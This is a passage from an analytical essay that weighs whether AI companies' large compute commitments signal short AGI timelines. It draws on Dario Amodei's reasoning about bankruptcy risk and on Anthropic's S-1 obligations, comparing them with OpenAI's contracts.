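Justifying 30 gigawatts in 2030 requires a forecast as well as evidence of today's shortage. Altman said OpenAI was "taking a forward bet" that its revenue would keep growing steeply. An AI company can also make such a bet more safely than most businesses. Amodei explained in a February 2026 interview that a developer first decides how much computing to buy, and demand then determines how it divides the computers. If sales disappoint, more of them go to research. They still cost the same, but being able to use them for research lowers the loss from buying too many, so a large order is reasonable even at a lower probability of needing it for customers.

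### Amodei's reason for not buying more

Amodei gave that interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked him why a company expecting AGI within a few years wasn't buying as much computing as it could get. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center," the phrase he prefers to AGI, at 90% or more within ten years. He also had a roughly 50-50 hunch that it would take only one to three years.

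He answered that he was much less sure when the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years after the technology arrived, or even five, though he doubted it would be that slow. Buyers have to reserve a data center a year or two ahead, so they commit to the cost before knowing the revenue.

He said Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing a year to match, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if revenue grew only fivefold, or the growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt", he said. Fortune (2026) reported the argument in mid-February.

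This table extends his example to a smaller purchase of $300 billion a year, a figure he also mentioned. It assumes that all revenue goes to computing.

| Revenue growth in 2026 and 2027 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2027 | After paying $1 trillion a year | After paying $300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | $0 | $700 billion |
| Ninefold each year | $810 billion | −$190 billion | $510 billion |
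| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$50 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$200 billion |

A company might persuade investors to cover a gap of $50 billion, but it could not cover a gap of $750 billion, which is more than five times what Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026. The smaller purchase gives up some profit if growth stays very fast but makes ruin much less likely.

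Patel objected that a country of geniuses would be worth $5 trillion even if existing companies were slow to hire it, because the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that $1 trillion of computing a year would bring some gain over $300 billion, but not enough to justify the risk of bankruptcy. He added that a company couldn't sign for $10 trillion of computing starting in mid-2027 anyway, because the world can't produce that much. Patel then said that Anthropic's behavior looked compatible with expecting trillions of dollars of value in ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how trillions in revenue wouldn't arrive before 2030.

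Patel treated modest compute purchases as a sign of long timelines, the reverse of the usual inference about Stargate. If Amodei is sincere, that inference fails, because his order depended on when he expected revenue and how much risk of bankruptcy he would accept, as well as on when he expected AGI. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027 but the revenue took another five years, a five-year compute contract starting then would end just as the money came in.

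He also had reasons to sound careful. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, was preparing to sell shares, and benefits if investors see its rivals as reckless. In the interview he said he had the impression that some other companies had "not written down the spreadsheet". But the arithmetic holds whatever his motives. It also means that expecting AGI soon doesn't by itself make a company likely to sign an enormous contract. This lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, as well as raising questions about the denominator.

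At the time, OpenAI had signed for far more computing relative to its revenue than a cautious buyer would have, although the stated AGI timeline of Anthropic's Dario Amodei was at least as short as that of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The difference in their spending commitments is easier to explain by how willing each was to risk bankruptcy than by when each expected AGI.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of obligations

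Eight months later, on October 26, Anthropic filed its listing documents, including its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Early reports of its total commitments ranged from $542 billion to roughly $800 billion, probably because they counted leases and conditional deals differently. By the November 10 amendment, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

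The contracts have the same mixture of firm and flexible terms as OpenAI's, but Anthropic had to disclose more of them:

- Its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to at least $276.2 billion, though it pays only as they deliver (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).
- About $213.8 billion of the total, or nearly a quarter, was conditional or open to termination in early November.
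- Its first contract with SpaceX, from May, was worth up to $45 billion, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. At $1.25 billion a month, the firm part was less than $4 billion.
- Another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments lies outside the total (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026)).

Anthropic also rents almost everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

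Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money. Broadcom can provide up to $42 billion through notes that pay Anthropic's chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Circular financing is therefore a feature of the industry, and finding it at OpenAI tells us little about why OpenAI in particular wants so much computing.

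The two companies' commitments now look similar relative to revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year, so its obligations equal about 13 years of sales. OpenAI's contracts with public prices total $730 billion, or nearly 15 years of sales at $50 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's total includes long leases and OpenAI's leaves out the Ohio campus.

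Anthropic is better placed to pay in the short run. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. After that, it depends on customers who can mostly leave at short notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Revenue growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.7-fold growth a year, slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute a year.

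Amodei has kept to his own rule on buying compute. Anthropic's payments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, far below the $1 trillion he refused to commit. He said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, and revenue has since grown faster than tenfold a year. Even a cautious buyer would have ordered much more after such growth. It can explain the large orders without any change in Amodei's beliefs about AGI, which he already expected within about three years when he explained why he wouldn't buy more.

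Anthropic's leaders might still have privately shortened their timelines during 2026, as AI sped up the company's research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, at the core of the business plan. That makes Anthropic's orders poor evidence of what a company without short timelines would buy, but better evidence of how much a company's orders can change while its leader's stated timeline stays about the same.

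### The explanations compared

Each cell in this table gives whether an explanation, taken alone, would lead us to expect the observation.

| Observation | AGI soon | Securing supply | Raising money | Ordinary demand | Does it help to tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans 30 GW by 2030 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, with fast growth | No |
| Letters of intent for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Possibly | A little, in favor of supply or publicity |
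| AMD and Nvidia tie shares or investment to chip purchases | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes, in favor of raising money, but Anthropic has similar deals |
| OpenAI didn't publicize the price of its Oracle contract | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, against raising money as the main reason for that contract |
| OpenAI cut prices while reporting a shortage | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | No | A little, against a shortage for paying customers |
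| OpenAI signed another contract while its sales were flat | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Less likely | Not yet, because two months is too short |
| OpenAI's published terms include no premium for early delivery | Less likely | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | A little, against AGI soon, but most terms are secret |
| Microsoft took the site next to Abilene | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, because its leader doubted that AGI was near |
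| Amodei expected AGI soon but refused to buy $1 trillion a year | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, because expected revenue limited the purchase |
| Anthropic's obligations grew after its revenue did | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes, in favor of demand, unless its leaders' timelines also shortened |
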